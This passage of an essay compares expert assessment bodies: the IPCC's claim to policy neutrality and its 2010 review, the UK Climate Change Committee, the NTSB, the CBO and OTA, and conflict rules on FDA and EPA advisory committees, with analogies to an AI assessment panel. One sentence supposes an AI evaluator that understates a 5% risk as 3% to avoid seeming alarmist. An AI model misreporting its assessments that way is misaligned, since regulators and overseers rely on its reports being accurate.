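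Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired the working group responsible for these scenarios, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed something similar in 2015. They thought assessors should act as map-makers, exploring several routes to a goal and showing where each one leads, including its side effects. Policymakers would then choose a route without a recommendation from the panel, or reconsider the goal if every route looked bad. For example, a government might accept a higher temperature limit after learning how much farmland the bioenergy would need. Edenhofer and Kowarsch also wanted the maps to reflect different moral views.

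Map-makers face the same difficulty as Pielke's honest brokers, since someone has to choose which routes to show. Beck and another co-author, Jeroen Oomen, argue that the panel has acted as a "corridor-maker", narrowing the choice to a few paths that experts consider authoritative. Its economic models tend to calculate the cheapest path for the world as a whole, so they can leave out more radical ideas, such as giving up economic growth as a goal. Modellers have started to explore such scenarios, but some governments would probably accuse the panel of promoting them if it gave them more space.

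### What the 2010 review found

The panel's worst crisis, which had little to do with policy recommendations, began in late 2009 when someone released private emails between climate scientists, many of whom had contributed to the panel's reports. Critics claimed that the emails showed attempts to misrepresent data. Soon afterwards it emerged that the panel's 2007 report was seriously wrong about how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting. The panel took more than a month to issue an official statement, and even then did not say whether it had made a mistake.

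In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, a network of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council appointed a committee of 12, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, and gathered views from more than 400 people. It did not reassess the climate science. Shapiro said at the launch that people had questioned the glacier claim during the review process but that the authors had not dealt with their comments, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by InterAcademy Council on its Review* (2010).

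The committee concluded that the panel's assessments had been successful overall. But it found that the panel's spokespeople had not always kept to the mandate, and warned that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility". Many respondents to its questionnaire had raised the same concern. This is good evidence that the panel's own community was worried, but it doesn't show how much damage any particular statement did. The committee also pointed out that audiences may mistake a leader's personal opinion for the panel's official position, however carefully the leader words it.

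Several of the committee's recommendations were about management. It wanted an executive committee that could act between the panel's annual meetings and would include people from outside climate science. It also called for a full-time executive director and a chair who would serve for one report cycle instead of two. It wanted review editors to make sure that authors responded to the most important criticisms. It also recommended a communications strategy and a strict conflict-of-interest policy, which the panel had never had for its leaders and authors. Pielke and others had questioned Pachauri's work as an adviser to energy companies and a member of their boards, but the committee did not investigate those claims.

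The committee's findings on uncertainty are relevant to Betz's later argument for hedged claims, which used the panel's guidance as a model. The committee found that authors in the 2007 report had attached "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute, such as one that nearly all European regions would suffer from "some future impacts" of climate change. Such a claim is very secure but almost useless to a government deciding how high to build a sea wall. The committee wanted authors to give probabilities only for clearly defined outcomes supported by enough evidence, and to explain how they had reached their ratings.

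### The rules that followed

Governments broadly welcomed the review. In comments the IPCC (2010) collected, Finland urged the panel to "refrain from political statements" and said that scientists could usefully help to make policy, but not as part of the panel's work. According to IISD's *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011), the panel set up an executive committee and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011. It added enforcement procedures for the policy that November and announced a full communications strategy in June 2012.

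The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy restricts financial interests much more than opinions. Under the last amended version (IPCC, 2016), a conflict exists when someone could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. Authors must disclose relevant jobs, investments and research funding before they start, and may have to sell an investment or step aside from a discussion. In exceptional cases, an author with a conflict may stay because nobody else could make the same contribution, but the panel must then publicly disclose the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author.

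An author who supports a carbon tax but would not profit from one has no conflict of interest under these rules. The panel calls such a view a bias, and tries to balance it by choosing co-authors with different views. The InterAcademy Council suggested that the panel also consider whether people's speeches, articles or other activities revealed a fixed position. The final policy omits this test, although authors may have to disclose a seat on the board of an advocacy group.

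The panel's communications rules depend on whether people are speaking for the panel or for themselves. Those speaking for the panel must stick to its approved reports and, under the strategy the IPCC (2016) last amended, avoid statements that "could be interpreted as advocacy". Authors may campaign under their own names, but guidance adopted by the IPCC (2011) asks them to make clear that they are not representing the panel. The guidance says it is not meant to restrict volunteers' own professional activities. It advises more caution for the most senior leaders, because the public often can't tell which role they are speaking in.

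If an AI assessment panel copied these rules, an ordinary author could sign a letter urging the Senate to require outside tests, as long as she did not present it as the panel's view. The chair could also sign it, but doing so might damage the panel. An author with shares in an AI company would face more difficulty under the rules than either of them.

The panel's authors seem to share the aim behind its rules. For *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, Gundersen interviewed climate scientists who had written for the panel and found that they supported the ideal of value-free science, both when informing policymakers and when speaking in public. But they also believed that scientists have moral responsibilities and should produce work useful for policy, and Gundersen argues that these beliefs strain that ideal.

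### Should the panel still call itself neutral?

In *Neutrality, Relevance, Prescription, and the IPCC* (2017), the philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown argue that the panel's claim to be policy-neutral is extremely misleading. They also think misunderstandings of the claim have harmed the panel's work and image. They suggest keeping the idea of neutrality but interpreting it in a way that the panel can defend and that matches what it actually does, and they advise future assessment bodies to describe their aims more carefully.

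A report that describes severe harm from continued emissions gives almost any reader a reason to reduce them, even if it never mentions a policy. The reader may still prefer a carbon tax, nuclear power or flood defences. The UN climate panel can therefore be fairly neutral between responses without being neutral about whether climate change is a problem. Someone who expects neutrality on both will feel deceived. The panel promises less by calling itself "non-prescriptive" than it would by calling itself "neutral", and it is more likely to keep that promise.

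Pielke wants the panel to change its behaviour more than its vocabulary. He objected to a speech that its current chair, Jim Skea, gave at the COP29 climate summit in 2024. Skea stressed the urgency and benefits of acting soon, said that wind and solar had by far the largest potential in the energy sector, and told governments that joining the Global Methane Pledge could quickly reduce warming. Pielke argues that a neutral panel would have compared a wider range of technologies and left calls for action to campaigners. He wants the panel to act as a science arbiter on factual questions and an honest broker on policy questions.

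Some of Pielke's examples are stronger than others. Research can address how much wind and solar power could cut emissions, and a chair may report the answer. The remark about methane is harder to defend. Skea phrased it as a prediction, but he picked out one voluntary agreement and described only its advantages. Listeners could easily hear that as an endorsement, which is enough to make the remark a problem under the panel's own rules. Pielke also thinks the panel is risking public confidence, but a speech can't show whether it has lost any.

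Both arguments start from a mismatch between what the panel promises and what it does. Havstad and Brown would mostly fix this by making the promise more accurate, and Pielke by enforcing the existing promise, though the panel could do both.

### Did the controversies reduce trust?

The InterAcademy Council cited opinion polls from the United States and Britain that showed public confidence in climate science had fallen by 2010. It later claimed that the panel's poor communication contributed to the decline. The polls can't show this, because the emails, the glacier mistake and the slow response all came within a few months, and people may also have changed their minds for unrelated reasons.

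They are even weaker evidence about the effect of policy advocacy. The public arguments in those months were mostly about whether scientists had been honest and careful, so confidence might have fallen just as far if the panel's leaders had never mentioned a policy. To isolate the effect of advocacy, researchers need survey experiments in which only the scientist's statement changes. An IPCC communications report nevertheless treats neutrality as the foundation of the panel's credibility. That belief is reasonable, but the crisis of 2009 and 2010 did not test it.

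### Has neutrality protected the panel from political attack?

On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. The order, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), describes them as contrary to American interests. *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (JURIST, 2026) quotes the administration's complaint that many of them promote "radical climate policies". The complaint was about the group as a whole, so it doesn't prove that the White House was accusing the IPCC of prescribing policy.

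The panel has no formal exit procedure, so a country leaves by no longer taking part. The United States had begun to do so before its withdrawal, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the subject. In March 2025 it missed a full meeting of the panel for the first time since 1988, and it contributed no money that year. It had previously provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions, or some $67 million. At the time of the withdrawal, however, 55 people at US institutions were still helping to write the next reports. Universities had formed an alliance to support them, and the alliance also helps to nominate experts, according to AGU's *Call for Experts for Upcoming IPCC Work*.

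Neutrality did not keep the United States in the panel. Harvey and Schonhardt (2026), in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*, link the withdrawal to the president's views on global warming. If those views are the main reason, stricter neutrality would not have helped, because he objects to the panel's scientific findings and it could satisfy him only by changing them.

But the earlier record is more favourable. American officials attended every full meeting for 37 years, including under George W. Bush, who rejected the Kyoto Protocol, and during Trump's first term, when the government cut the panel's funding. They might have left much sooner if the panel had openly recommended emissions cuts. They also had a say over every line of the summaries, which was a good reason to attend whatever they thought of the panel's neutrality, so we can't tell how much the ban on recommendations helped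 keep them there.

The panel now has problems with other governments too. At a meeting in Ethiopia in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on when to publish the next reports (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). Some want all three reports in 2028, in time for the next official review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others want to spread them over 2028 and 2029. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the campaigning organisation Third World Network, presents the slower schedule as a way to avoid "politicising" climate science.

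In November, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reported that scientists working on the reports had warned about the schedule and a shortage of money. The panel then agreed on only part of its 2027 budget, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the panel's finances. A rule against recommendations can't settle the dispute over dates, because whichever schedule governments choose will affect how much new evidence negotiators have at the Paris review.

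## Do bodies that refuse to recommend lose influence?

A body that refuses to recommend policies may gain credibility but lose influence, because a minister who wants to know what to do can ask someone else. The UN climate panel (IPCC) is one test of this. The UK's Climate Change Committee and the US National Transportation Safety Board both assess problems and recommend solutions. Congress created the Congressional Budget Office and the Office of Technology Assessment, and neither made recommendations. These cases don't show that recommending makes a body more influential. It seems to matter more whether the law obliges someone to use the body's work or reply to it.

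### How governments use the climate panel's reports

In 2024 Pollitt and four co-authors examined how much attention the panel's reports on limiting climate change receive. They found little media coverage, few online searches and little use in policy documents, according to *The Role of the IPCC in Assessing Actionable Evidence for Climate Policymaking*, a summary from New Economic Thinking, which one of the co-authors founded. They concluded that policymakers typically use the reports to justify acting on climate change, not to design policies. For example, a minister might cite the panel to explain why the country needs a climate law, but look elsewhere for help in writing it.

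Pollitt and his co-authors partly blame the panel's attempt to avoid prescribing policy. They argue that the attempt has led to a prescription anyway, because nearly all the models behind the panel's scenarios treat a single global carbon price as the best policy and anything else as inefficient. That does little to help a government choose between subsidies for heat pumps and stricter building standards. They also think the reports come too rarely to keep up with policymakers' needs.

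These authors have a stake in the argument, since they offer their own kind of model as an alternative. Their evidence also shows low use of the reports but not the cause. Officials might ignore a long global report that is several years old even if it ended with recommendations. The panel can also influence officials who never cite it, for instance through the scientists who advise them.

Other researchers disagree about how much the panel has achieved. Agrawala argued in 1998 that the UN climate treaty and the Kyoto Protocol would have been impossible without it. Industry-funded groups searched its reports for weaknesses, which he saw as indirect evidence of its influence. De Pryck responded twenty years later that people tend to claim such effects without demonstrating them. Lidskog and Sundqvist, who describe this dispute in a chapter of *Influence* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), also find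 it hard to tell whether the panel has changed policy.

### Erring "on the side of least drama"

The panel may also lose influence by being too cautious about the science. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", although critics often accuse them of exaggerating. Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

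Sea level is their main example. In 2001 the panel predicted an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the actual rise between 1993 and 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. By the time of the panel's 2007 report, parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models had simulated. The panel did not trust the models and had no agreed alternative, so it left possible rapid changes in ice flow out of its estimate of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. It explained the omission, but a coastal planner who saw only the range could easily have mistaken 59 centimetres for the worst case. Soon afterwards, several scientists published estimates of up to two metres. The panel had considered presenting its range as a probable lower bound, which would have made it much clearer that the rise could exceed 59 centimetres.

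Brysse and colleagues think fear of criticism adds to scientists' natural caution. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and conservative newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman then said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

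The panel has not always been too cautious, since its first report, in 1990, predicted more warming than followed. The research also does not show that the ban on recommendations causes the caution, which Brysse and colleagues attribute mainly to scientific norms, the search for consensus and outside attacks. But their findings suggest that keeping assessors out of policy debates would not remove every bias. An AI evaluator that reports a 5% risk as 3% to avoid sounding alarmist could change a regulator's decision just as easily as one that exaggerates the risk.

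### The 2018 report on 1.5°C

The panel's influence is easier to see in a report that governments requested. When they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they invited the panel to compare the effects of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming and to describe ways of staying within the lower limit. In October 2018, the panel reported that to stay within 1.5°C without much overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Net zero means that people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit.

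*Is Twitter Indicating a Change in MP’s Views on Climate Change?* (Ebrey, Hall and Willis, 2020) reports that public concern and demands for government action then surged. In June 2019 the UK committed in law to net zero by 2050. *Parliament needs a dedicated net-zero committee* (Sasse) notes that the debate took only an hour and a half.

The panel had not told the UK to do this. It described what the world as a whole would need to do, which left open how much of the work a rich country should take on. The Climate Change Committee made that judgment and recommended the 2050 target in May 2019. The government had indicated before the panel's report appeared that it would ask for this advice, so the UK might have tightened its target without the report. Still, the panel's refusal to recommend did not stop the committee from using its findings.

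Lidskog and Sundqvist think the IPCC's 1.5°C report did less than earlier reports to compile existing evidence and more to formulate policy proposals. They want the panel to support countries with open policy advice, because countries set their own targets under the Paris Agreement. But more than 40 countries now have their own climate advisory bodies, which know much more about local politics and budgets than the panel does. The case for advice from the panel is stronger for countries without such a body.

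### The UK Climate Change Committee

Parliament created the Climate Change Committee in the Climate Change Act 2008. The committee must recommend a "carbon budget", a limit on the UK's greenhouse gas emissions over a five-year period, normally 12 years before the period begins. Ministers then propose a budget and Parliament votes on it. If the ministers' budget differs from the committee's recommendation, they must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament every year on the country's progress, and the government has to respond.

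The UK has set all seven carbon budgets at the level the committee recommended. *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2018) describes the first five, and the government's list, *Carbon Budgets*, confirms that the sixth and seventh matched the advice. The seventh requires a cut of about 87% from 1990 levels by 2038–42. But the government has not followed all of the committee's advice about the budgets. In 2011 it ignored a recommendation to tighten two earlier budgets, and in 2016 it left out international shipping emissions, which it first included in the sixth budget.

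The committee has had far less success with its recommendations on how to meet the budgets. *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a CAST paper by Dudley and colleagues, compares the recommendations in the committee's progress reports from 2009 to 2020 with the government's replies. The government accepted 23% of the 592 it answered, hardly any in full. It rejected 47% of the recommendations on cutting emissions and gave a non-committal answer to another 31%.

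The same experts made both kinds of recommendation to the same governments, so the act of recommending can't explain the difference. One explanation is that ministers have to publish their reasons for rejecting a carbon budget but can reply vaguely to other advice. Another is that a distant target requires little of today's ministers, whereas a programme to insulate homes requires spending now. Both probably matter. The committee does sometimes get its way by repeating itself. According to the Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies*, the government was nearly five times as likely to accept advice on adapting to climate change if the committee had given it before.

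### What politicians do with the committee's work

As another measure of the committee's influence, Averchenkova and colleagues counted its mentions in the official record of parliamentary debates. They found 856 between December 2008 and May 2018. From 2010 to 2017, members mentioned the committee 718 times and the UN climate panel only 151 times. This comparison favours the committee because it was set up to advise Parliament and members sometimes had to vote on its advice. Its chair, Lord Deben, also sat in the House of Lords and made 5.8% of all the mentions.

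Politicians mostly used the committee's work to support positions they already held. Labour, which was in opposition for most of the period, made about 60% of the mentions of the committee in the House of Commons. In the debates on carbon budgets, every speaker who cited the committee in a direct call for action wanted more ambitious policy. Pollitt and his co-authors saw a similar use of the UN panel's reports as a sign of limited influence, but politicians evidently use experts to justify action whether or not the experts make recommendations.

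In a peer-reviewed article, *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (2021), Averchenkova and her co-authors concluded that all the major parties used the committee's analysis and that there was little evidence of politicisation. One co-author, Fankhauser, had been a member of the committee until 2016, as their earlier report disclosed. Counts of mentions in the parliamentary record can't show whether anyone changed their mind, and the record they studied ends in 2018.

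The parties no longer agree. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if they won the next election. *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025) disputes the case for repeal. In June 2026 the House of Commons approved the seventh carbon budget by 329 votes to 93, but every Conservative and Reform UK member who voted opposed it (TheyWorkForYou, *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). The day before, the House of Lords had voted 61 to 60 to express regret about the budget's likely effects on energy prices and industry (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). The committee still got the budget it recommended, but a future majority could repeal the law that gives its advice so much weight.

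### The US National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and at sea. According to the encyclopedia entry *National Transportation Safety Board*, the board relied on the Department of Transportation for funding and administrative support when Congress created it in 1967. The department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, so the board might have to criticise the department that funded it.

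Accident investigators need independence so that they can say when a regulator's decision contributed to an accident. In 1972, a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended changes to the door. Instead of ordering them, the FAA let the manufacturer arrange changes voluntarily. In March 1974, another DC-10 lost a cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Congress cut the board's remaining ties to the Department of Transportation, and the NTSB became fully independent on April 1, 1975 (NTSB, *We Are All Safer*, 2005).

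Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the regulator but let it make recommendations. After an investigation, the board's five members decide on the probable cause and send recommendations to regulators, companies or anyone else who could prevent a similar accident. The recipients can refuse, but the Secretary of Transportation must answer within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any recommendation, and the board publicly rates the response. The board can recommend a safety measure without showing that its benefits justify its cost. This leaves much of the risk management to regulators such as the FAA, which generally has to weigh the costs and benefits of a new rule.

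The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* lists an acceptance rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. An FAA fact sheet, reported on by the aviation journalist Pimentel, similarly said that the two agencies agree on a course of action about 80% of the time.

But the rate depends heavily on who is counting and which recommendations they include. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* shows that in 2025 the board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, a success rate of 88% that leaves out every recommendation still waiting for action. The record looks much worse for railways, where the federal regulator had acted on only 5 of 81 recommendations, according to a journalism centre's January 2026 calculation reported in Trains.com's *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). The board has the same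 right to recommend in both fields, so its success must also depend on the regulator and the industry.

Even a disaster that gets national attention may not lead to quick action. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board issued 50 recommendations a year later. Six months after that, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained that the country was no closer to addressing many of the safety gaps and urged Congress to act, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

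### Two congressional offices that did not recommend

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, partly to stop relying on the president's budget figures. Its first director, the economist Alice Rivlin, decided that it would not recommend policies, and the office still follows that rule. It estimates a bill's cost and some of its other effects. It also publishes lists of ways to reduce the deficit, with arguments for and against each one, which is close to Pielke's idea of an honest broker.

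The CBO can still do a lot of damage to a bill. In 1994 it estimated that President Clinton's health plan would initially increase the deficit, although the administration had promised savings. In March 2017 it estimated that a Republican plan to replace much of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health law, would leave 24 million more people without insurance by 2026. Opponents repeated that number constantly, and the Senate rejected the last version of the repeal effort that July. The CBO never said that either plan was a bad idea. We can't know whether the plans would have passed without its estimates, since both had many other problems.

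The CBO owes much of this influence to Congress's rules. It must prepare an estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and some budget rules allow members to block a bill that costs too much. Senators may therefore have to rewrite a bill because of its CBO estimate, even if they never read CBO reports.

But Congress can work around its own rules. In 2025 Senate Republicans measured their tax bill against a baseline that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue anyway, which made extending them look almost free. Congress passed the bill even though, by the CBO's usual method, it would add an estimated $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years.

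The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) also worked for Congress under a similar limit on its mandate, but it had no such place in the legislative process. Congress created it in 1972 to explain the effects of new technologies. Its roughly 750 reports set out policy options and their likely consequences without choosing between them. A board of six Democrats and six Republicans, drawn equally from the House and Senate, oversaw its work.

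Congress nevertheless stopped funding the OTA in 1995. Republicans had won control of both chambers in 1994 and wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own spending, although the OTA cost only about $22 million a year. Critics said that its reports took too long and that other organisations could do the work. Some conservatives also distrusted it, partly because its reports in the 1980s were sceptical of President Reagan's plan for missile defence. Those reports could anger the plan's supporters without recommending that it be cancelled.

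Some Republicans fought to keep the OTA, so the vote against it wasn't simply a judgment that it was biased. The OTA was also easy to cut because no bill had to wait for its reports, whereas Congress would have struggled to run its budget process without the CBO. In July 2017, at the height of the health care dispute, the House rejected a proposal to eliminate 89 jobs at the CBO.

### What can five cases show?

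| Body | Does it recommend? | Must anyone use or answer its work? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate panel | No | No | Governments use its reports mainly to justify action |
| Climate Change Committee | Yes | Yes, by law | All seven carbon budgets matched its advice, but the government accepted only 23% of its other recommendations |
| NTSB | Yes | Yes, the Department of Transportation must reply | About 80% acceptance by its own count, but far less from the rail regulator |
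| Congressional Budget Office | No | Yes, under Congress's budget rules | Its estimates can force changes to bills |
| Office of Technology Assessment | No | No | Congress stopped funding it in 1995 |

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) are the most useful comparison, because they served the same Congress for two decades and neither made recommendations. The CBO became part of the legislative process, while Congress closed the OTA. A body can therefore stay influential without making recommendations, but refusing to make them doesn't protect it from politicians. The OTA might have done better if it had recommended policies, or it might have made enemies and closed sooner.

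We can't conclude much more than this, because the bodies differ in many other ways. Almost everyone wants fewer plane crashes, so the NTSB mostly faces arguments about cost and method. The Climate Change Committee's advice affects how people heat their homes and what they eat. Political systems differ too. Denmark also has an independent climate council, but observers thought it had little influence because Danish parties settle climate policy through agreements among themselves, according to ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses*.

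Political support may also explain both a body's power to recommend and its influence. Politicians who intend to act are more likely to ask for recommendations and to require ministers to answer them. Britain's main parties already agreed on the need to cut emissions when they set up the Climate Change Committee, and that agreement could account for the committee's early success as well as its powers.

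Influence is also hard to compare because a body that makes no recommendations has no acceptance rate. Bodies that do recommend will therefore tend to have more visible successes, but some of those successes are not real influence. Suppose a regulator accepts 80 of a board's 100 recommendations but had already planned to do 70 of those 80. The board's acceptance rate is 80%, but it has changed only ten decisions. Dudley and colleagues found a hint of this in the UK, where the government was less likely to reject advice on adaptation that supported its existing policies.

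A body that is barred from making recommendations probably loses the most influence when nobody has to use its assessments and no other body turns them into advice. An AI assessment panel in that position could publish excellent estimates that legislators never act on. A legal duty to respond to the panel's assessments would help without requiring the panel to recommend anything. For example, a law could make a regulator explain publicly why it allowed the release of a model that the panel had rated as high-risk.

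### Advice required by law and campaigning

The success of the Climate Change Committee and the NTSB is not good evidence that assessors should campaign. When the committee recommends a carbon budget, it is giving policy advice that Parliament requires. Ministers know when to expect the advice, and the committee can't withhold it because it might embarrass the committee's allies.

The NTSB goes further and lists "advocating for implementation of safety recommendations" among its duties. Homendy's appeal to Congress was advocacy by any ordinary definition, but the board had already investigated the collision and published its findings when it pressed for the changes it had recommended. Congress funds the board, which has no donors who might want a particular law. An AI evaluator that endorses a bill and then tests models to see whether the bill is needed reverses that order, and readers have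 more reason to wonder whether the endorsement affected the tests.

Critics don't always accept the distinction. *The Climate Change Committee is no longer just an advisory body* (2021), from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, quotes the institute's Annabel Denham accusing the committee of acting like "an eco-activist NGO". She objected that its advice had spread into more and more areas of life, including foreign aid. Some of this was unavoidable because Parliament had given the committee a broad remit. But an adviser is easier to defend when it can show that someone asked it the question it is answering.

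## Which financial interests keep an expert off a science advisory committee?

Few financial interests keep an expert off a US science advisory committee. More often, an expert with a conflict of interest stays on the committee but sits out the discussions or votes it affects, and sometimes the agency lets her take part anyway. The rules are flexible because the people who know most about a drug or a pollutant often receive money from someone with a stake in it. Studies of drug committees suggest that members with certain financial ties tend to vote differently, though usually not enough to change the committee's decision. But the rules also let officials change the advice they get, because officials help determine who can serve when they decide which interests count as conflicts.

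### From appointment to recusal

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most committees of outside experts that advise federal agencies. Each committee needs a charter defining its mission and duties, and it must follow rules on announcing its meetings and opening them to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. The law's text, in the General Services Administration's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2013), calls for members to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The law also bars the appointing official and special interests from inappropriately influencing the committee's advice.

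The balance requirement applies to the committee as a whole. A committee whose members had no conflicts of interest could still be badly lopsided, and several members could work for rival companies without making it unbalanced. A different law covers each member's own finances.

That law, section 208 of the federal criminal code, covers advisers whom the government appoints for their expertise, because they count as "special government employees" while they serve. It does not cover people who openly represent an industry or another interest group. According to an official summary, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, employees may not participate "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter that will affect their financial interests. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an employer or a prospective employer count too. The law applies only if the matter and the financial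 interest have a close causal link, and breaking it can lead to prison.

Suppose the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks a cardiologist to help decide whether a new heart drug is safe. She has a conflict under section 208 if her husband owns shares in the manufacturer, but years of campaigning for faster drug approvals wouldn't give her one, because the section doesn't cover policy commitments.

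The FDA learns of the shares from a form the cardiologist must fill in before the meeting, listing investments, jobs, patents, research grants, consulting and paid speaking. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed this process in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) and called for the FDA to be more open about how it decides what counts as a conflict.

The agency can then give the cardiologist a waiver, which allows her to take part despite the conflict. It can do this if her interest is too small to be likely to affect her integrity. For advisory committees specifically, it can also do this if it certifies that its need for her services outweighs the potential for a conflict, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *5 C.F.R. Subpart C*. In practice, the FDA has considered the type of interest, whose it is and how much it is worth, according to *Improving the use of research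 evidence in guideline development*.

Without a waiver, the cardiologist has to recuse herself from that drug, but she can return when the committee discusses an unrelated one. The FDA can also let an adviser attend but not vote. Exclusion from the committee is much harsher, because it keeps her out of every discussion, including those in which she has no stake.

Members of the vaccine committee at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) are expected to recuse themselves from any product for which they have a current conflict of interest, while the FDA's vaccine committee can use waivers to keep members whose expertise is essential.

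### Do conflicts change the votes?

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied the transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At least one committee member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of members' appearances ended in recusal. The team then recounted one yes-or-no vote about a specific drug from each of 76 meetings, leaving out the people who had conflicts. The recount was less favourable to the drug in 31 meetings and more favourable in 8, but the majority did not switch sides in any meeting.

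The study does not prove that the FDA's rules were working. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reports that the agency's supporters took it as proof, even though prominent critics of the FDA wrote it. But the vote was unanimous in 34 of the 76 meetings, so removing a few people could not have reversed it. The study also left out a February 2005 meeting about three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the advisers who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

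Similarly, when a cancer committee reviewed three immunotherapy drugs, members with conflict-of-interest waivers voted to keep an approved use more than three-quarters of the time, compared with about two-thirds of the time for members without conflicts. One of the six decisions would have gone the other way without the members who had waivers, according to the Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*.

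Lurie and colleagues had too few meetings to compare different kinds of tie properly. Only 11 were suitable for testing whether ties to the drug's own maker affected individual votes. Advisers with ties to a competitor were about 20% more likely than advisers without such ties to vote for the drug, against their apparent financial interest. The team suggested that any tie to a drug company might reflect a generally favourable attitude to the industry.

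A much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It compared advisers who had ties only to the company seeking approval (the sponsor) with advisers who also had ties to its competitors.

She reported the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means that the tie made no difference. The last column below converts each ratio into the probability that an adviser with that tie would support the sponsor, in a vote where an adviser with no ties would have a 50% chance of doing so.

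| Adviser's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of supporting the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| On an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

An adviser who worked with several companies therefore voted much like one who worked with none, but an adviser on the sponsor's own advisory board was far more likely to support it. Owning a stake in the sponsor or giving paid talks for it, without ties to its competitors, also went with more favourable votes, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*

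The study can't prove that the money changed anyone's vote. A company may invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already like its drug, and they might have voted the same way without being paid. Ties to several companies could be less of a problem, either because the interests cancel out or because companies compete to hire the most respected experts. A systematic review of 18 studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, found mixed evidence on whether members' conflicts affect votes.

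The review found a more consistent pattern among members of the public who speak at the meetings. Those with financial ties were more likely to speak in the drug's favour, and they don't have to recuse themselves because they don't vote. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to a meeting. Some committee members represent patients or consumers, and Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) note in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to these members' links with organisations that drug companies fund. Strict rules for scientists could therefore leave much industry influence in place.

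### Changing the advice by changing the rules

A conflict rule can change a committee's conclusions without mentioning anyone's opinions. Suppose a panel of 12 votes on whether to call an AI model high-risk:

- Five members have government research grants, and they vote 4 to 1 for the label.
- Four consult for AI companies, and they vote 3 to 1 against it.
- Three have neither kind of tie, and they vote 2 to 1 for it.

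The committee votes 7 to 5 to give the model the label. If officials had barred people with government grants, the vote would have been 4 to 3 against the label. If they had barred company consultants instead, it would have been 6 to 2 in favor. Officials could defend either rule as an ordinary ethics measure, and some might sincerely believe in it.

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), issued a directive barring anyone currently receiving an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He said that members of three committees had received $77 million in such grants over three years, and that advisers should be independent of the agency. His argument has some merit, since a scientist who depends on an agency for money might hesitate to criticise it.

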